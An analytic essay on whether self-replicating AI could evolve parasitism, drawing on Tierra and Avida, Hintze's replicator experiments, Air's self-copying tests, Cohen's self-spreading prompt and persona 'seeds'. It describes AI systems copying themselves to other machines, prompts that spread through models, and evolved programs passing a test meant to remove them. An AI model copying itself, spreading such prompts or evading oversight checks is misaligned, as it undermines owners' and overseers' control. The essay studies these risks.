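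Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels overstate the evidence in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They say that current systems have performed "unauthorized self-copying" and cite Air's tests, but the researchers in those tests had told the models to copy themselves, on machines set up for the purpose. They acknowledge that this copying is not yet a consequence of evolution.

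### Exact copies and inherited change

Copying a file of weights normally reproduces every number exactly, so it has no counterpart to the errors that Ray built into Tierra. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, therefore concludes that a model that spreads by copying its weight file does not evolve, and examines other ways in which a language model could reproduce:

| What the offspring inherits | Source of changes | Result |
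|---|---|---|
| the exact weights | none | copies, but no evolution |
| a program that trains a new small model on the program's own text | errors when the model writes out the text | copying became more accurate |
| the weights of a small model, altered as its program copies them | random changes to the weights | populations died out, stopped varying or improved only a little |
| a program, plus knowledge learned from the parent's output | errors when the model writes out the text | the program survived almost intact, the knowledge only in part |
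| the weights, plus further training on an inherited collection of text | changes to the collection | untested |

In the experiments with inherited programs, each model wrote out a program, and a supervising system ran it to train the next model. In the first version, which had about a million weights, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. All the altered copies failed because the inherited text was almost entirely brittle code. When Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, some changes to the comments did no harm and passed to later generations.

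Hintze then built a deliberately inaccurate replicator, whose copies were exact only 5.5 per cent of the time, and gave each of 100 models the same amount of computation per generation. Models that copied accurately and with less computation left more descendants. After 16 generations, 92 per cent of copies were exact, mainly because of two accidental deletions. In an earlier run, Hintze had chosen the parents that used the least computation to reproduce, without regard to whether their offspring worked. One mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 places as a parent. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

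Another lineage took 107 steps to evolve from about chance level to perfect play in a simple game of catching falling blocks. Its program varied mainly the 64 letters that controlled the player. In these longer lineages, anything not under selection decayed. One lineage began with 100 facts that gave it no advantage, and after 300 steps it could answer only 84 of the questions about them.

The populations that inherited weights did much worse. Most mutations with any effect damaged the copying program, and average performance on the same game rose only from 50 per cent to between 57 and 60 per cent. In 12 of the 100 populations with the highest mutation rate, an error turned the instruction that altered the weights into a comment. Offspring were then exact copies, so none was broken, and these programs took over. Tierra's programs could not escape mutation in this way, because the simulator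 introduced the errors.

Hintze also tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small general-purpose language model with 0.6 billion weights, by training a new model on its output. After two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the new model could write out the inherited program well enough for most of its offspring to work. But on standard benchmarks it had only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Making the new model took two to three days on one graphics processor, and Hintze estimates that a population of 100 better copies would take four and a half years on a single consumer card. The smallest model that wrote a working replicator in Hintze's tests had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B.

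Agents can vary without any change to their weights, because the prompt, the harness code and the notes an agent stores between sessions are text that it can rewrite and pass on. Boudry discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites an agent's code and the system tests the new version on programming problems. Agents that do well become parents of further versions. As in the Digital Red Queen experiments, changes made by a language model are more likely than random ones to leave working code.

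Variation among copies can also make them harder to stop. Exact copies have the same weaknesses, so a defence that reliably stops one should stop the others in the same circumstances. If agents change their prompts or code as they spread, some versions may get past a defence that stops the rest.

### Text that spreads through language models

Language models have a weakness that resembles Tierra's open access to neighbouring code. They receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text, so a document or message that a model reads can change what it does next.

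Air and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Cohen and colleagues made a prompt that spread from one application to another. Broadly, such a prompt causes the model that reads it to repeat it in its output, where another model may read it. The prompt can copy itself only by using the model's processing, which makes it a parasite by the definition used for Tierra. It is more dependent than the parasite 0045aaa, which did part of the work itself.

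Spreading in this way would become evolution only if altered versions also arose, still worked, and spread at different rates. Language models might produce altered versions by rewording what they repeat, and rewording probably breaks ordinary language less often than flipping bits breaks machine code. But a prompt that depends on exact wording may be as easy to break as machine code.

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes a slower kind of copying that involves people. Lopez looked through at least hundreds of Reddit accounts whose owners said that their chatbot had "awakened" as a particular persona. The personas often wrote about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness. Users posted long statements on the personas' behalf, and in some accounts the chatbot eventually wrote almost every comment. Many users also published "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas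 in other people's chatbots, and "spores", files that describe one persona so that a user can restore it, sometimes on another company's model.

Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and the expected kind of persona appeared about half the time. This is evidence that text can carry a persona from one conversation to another, although the sample was small and Lopez judged the results herself. The accounts are weaker evidence of how common the pattern is or what causes it, because she selected them by looking for the pattern. She reports that the strongest predictors were drug use, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism, but this is hard to check without a comparison group.

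The personas may also resemble each other because they came from the same model. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sharp increase at the start of April, which she attributes mainly to a 27 March update to ChatGPT 4o, the model with which most cases began. If that model produced such personas for many users at once, they would be similar even if none had descended from another. To establish descent, someone would have to follow a seed through successive versions and show that its peculiarities reappear in the personas it produces.

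A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected that the users may believe they are helping vulnerable, conscious beings, which would be misguided altruism rather than parasitism. A text can spread through people whatever their motives, so this objection matters more for whether the users are victims. Lopez calls a persona parasitic when the relationship harms its user, mostly, she thinks, by reinforcing false beliefs. Tierra's definition requires only that the parasite use another program to reproduce, so it would include a harmless persona whose users spread its seeds and exclude a harmful one that never spread.

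*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's article, examines what the comparison with parasites predicts. It describes important differences from biology but treats the comparison as useful. The comparison suggests, for example, that seeds people copy more often should become more common, even if the personas they produce are no better for the users. Testing that would require counts of seeds over time, not only examples.

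### Who does the selecting

Tierra gave every new program processor time automatically, but a copied AI model needs a machine that someone owns and pays for. In Air's tests, even Qwen3.6-27B ran on a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Hintze thinks current large models need so much computing power that their covert spread would be easy to detect. As long as people control the machines, they influence which AI systems multiply. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) includes this influence in its model, in which AI systems design their successors but people at first decide which lineages get computing resources.

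Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among AI systems will produce undesirable traits. Natural selection acts on systems that compete and vary, and species that are selfish towards other species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones, so the most successful AI agents would tend to pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent but less understandable systems, because this reduces human control. An AI could be selfish in this sense without copying anything, so the claim extends well beyond programs like Tierra's parasites.

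Boudry and Friederich (2025) reply in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development resembles the breeding of domestic animals, because developers choose which systems to keep, and customers and regulators mostly want obedient, helpful ones. If people control reproduction, competition need not favour selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems reproducing in the wild without human supervision, which they call "going feral", could be a grave danger.

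In an April 2026 paper on "evolvable AI", Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose what reproduces, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. They think current research is moving towards ecosystems, partly because anyone can copy and modify open-weight models. Boudry answers that it is still breeding when many people choose for different reasons, as thousands of farmers and dog owners did in producing today's crops and dog breeds.

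The digital evolution results support parts of each position. In Tierra, exploitation appeared soon after copying began, as Hendrycks's argument would suggest. But Avida's private memory rules out such parasites, BFF's fixed program length removes their advantage, and selection among simulated protocells eliminated them. Selection favours whatever leaves more copies, and each system's rules determine whether exploitation does. Designers of AI systems can still set many of these rules, such as which files and machines an agent can reach.

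The results also make it less reassuring that people do the selecting. By Ofria's account, his Avida programs evolved to pass a test that was meant to remove them. Müller and colleagues make a related point about breeding AI, which is that testers can judge only how a system behaves, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. However, Ofria's account lacks data, and only a minority of the Z80 runs produced programs that ran differently during the check. This is evidence that a breeder's test can preserve unwanted traits, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

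In Hintze's experiments, traits that selection ignored decayed, which suggests another way domestication could fail. Obedience might also decay in a lineage of AI systems that learned from their predecessors if developers tested only for ability, though exact copies would keep it.

Evidence that AI systems do not seek dominance doesn't rule out exploitation, which can occur without desire. Tierra's first parasite had no desires and needed only one flipped bit. Boudry makes a reasonable argument that a desire for dominance does not come automatically with greater ability, and would have to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. He gives the example of chess computers, which have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control.

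According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the paper on evolvable AI, any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for ways of escaping it. The paper therefore recommends complete, central control. Tierra provides some support, since a new parasite evolved there that could live on hosts the old one could not. But a defence selects for escape only if variants arise that can get past it, and exact copying produces no variants. Defences can also succeed, as the hyperparasites did in Tierra and Ofria's final method did in Avida.

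Boudry expects that even feral AI would lead to a continuing arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But people wrote nearly all the new versions of those viruses. Parasites that wiped out their hosts leave little trace in nature, and in some simulations parasites destroyed the whole population. Boudry may still be right, but neither comparison is strong evidence for his view.

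Both sides would restrict self-replicating AI. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, the paper on evolvable AI proposes controlling replication and treating variants of a model as genetic material. Boudry supports a ban on AI agents that replicate themselves in the wild. The two sides disagree mainly about how close AI is to doing this. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, observe that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeding and ecosystems without measurable thresholds. They suggest assessing how evolvable the whole deployed system is, as well as how capable its model is.

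### What a 45-instruction parasite implies

The parasite 0045aaa exploited other programs without having a mind or a goal. This one case refutes the claim that an AI system must be highly intelligent or hostile before it can take resources from others.

To conclude that exploitation will evolve among AI systems, one must also assume that variants arise which still work, that they inherit what makes them spread, and that no one removes them first. Current systems meet these conditions only in part. Air's models copied themselves and used other machines, but their weights did not change. Hintze's small models inherited changes, but the supervising system kept each one out of the others' files, so none could live on another's code. Seeds for chatbot personas pass between models and people, but it is unknown whether successful changes accumulate in them.

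These gaps may not last. Researchers can let agents rewrite their own code, and someone could release such agents deliberately. Hintze thinks the nearer risk comes from tiny models, which need little enough computing power to evolve today and could adapt to a narrow harmful purpose.

An AI system can cause harm by copying itself even if it does not evolve. In Air's demonstration, every copy in the chain used the same weights, and each could have attacked another machine. Computer worms have spread without useful mutations for decades.
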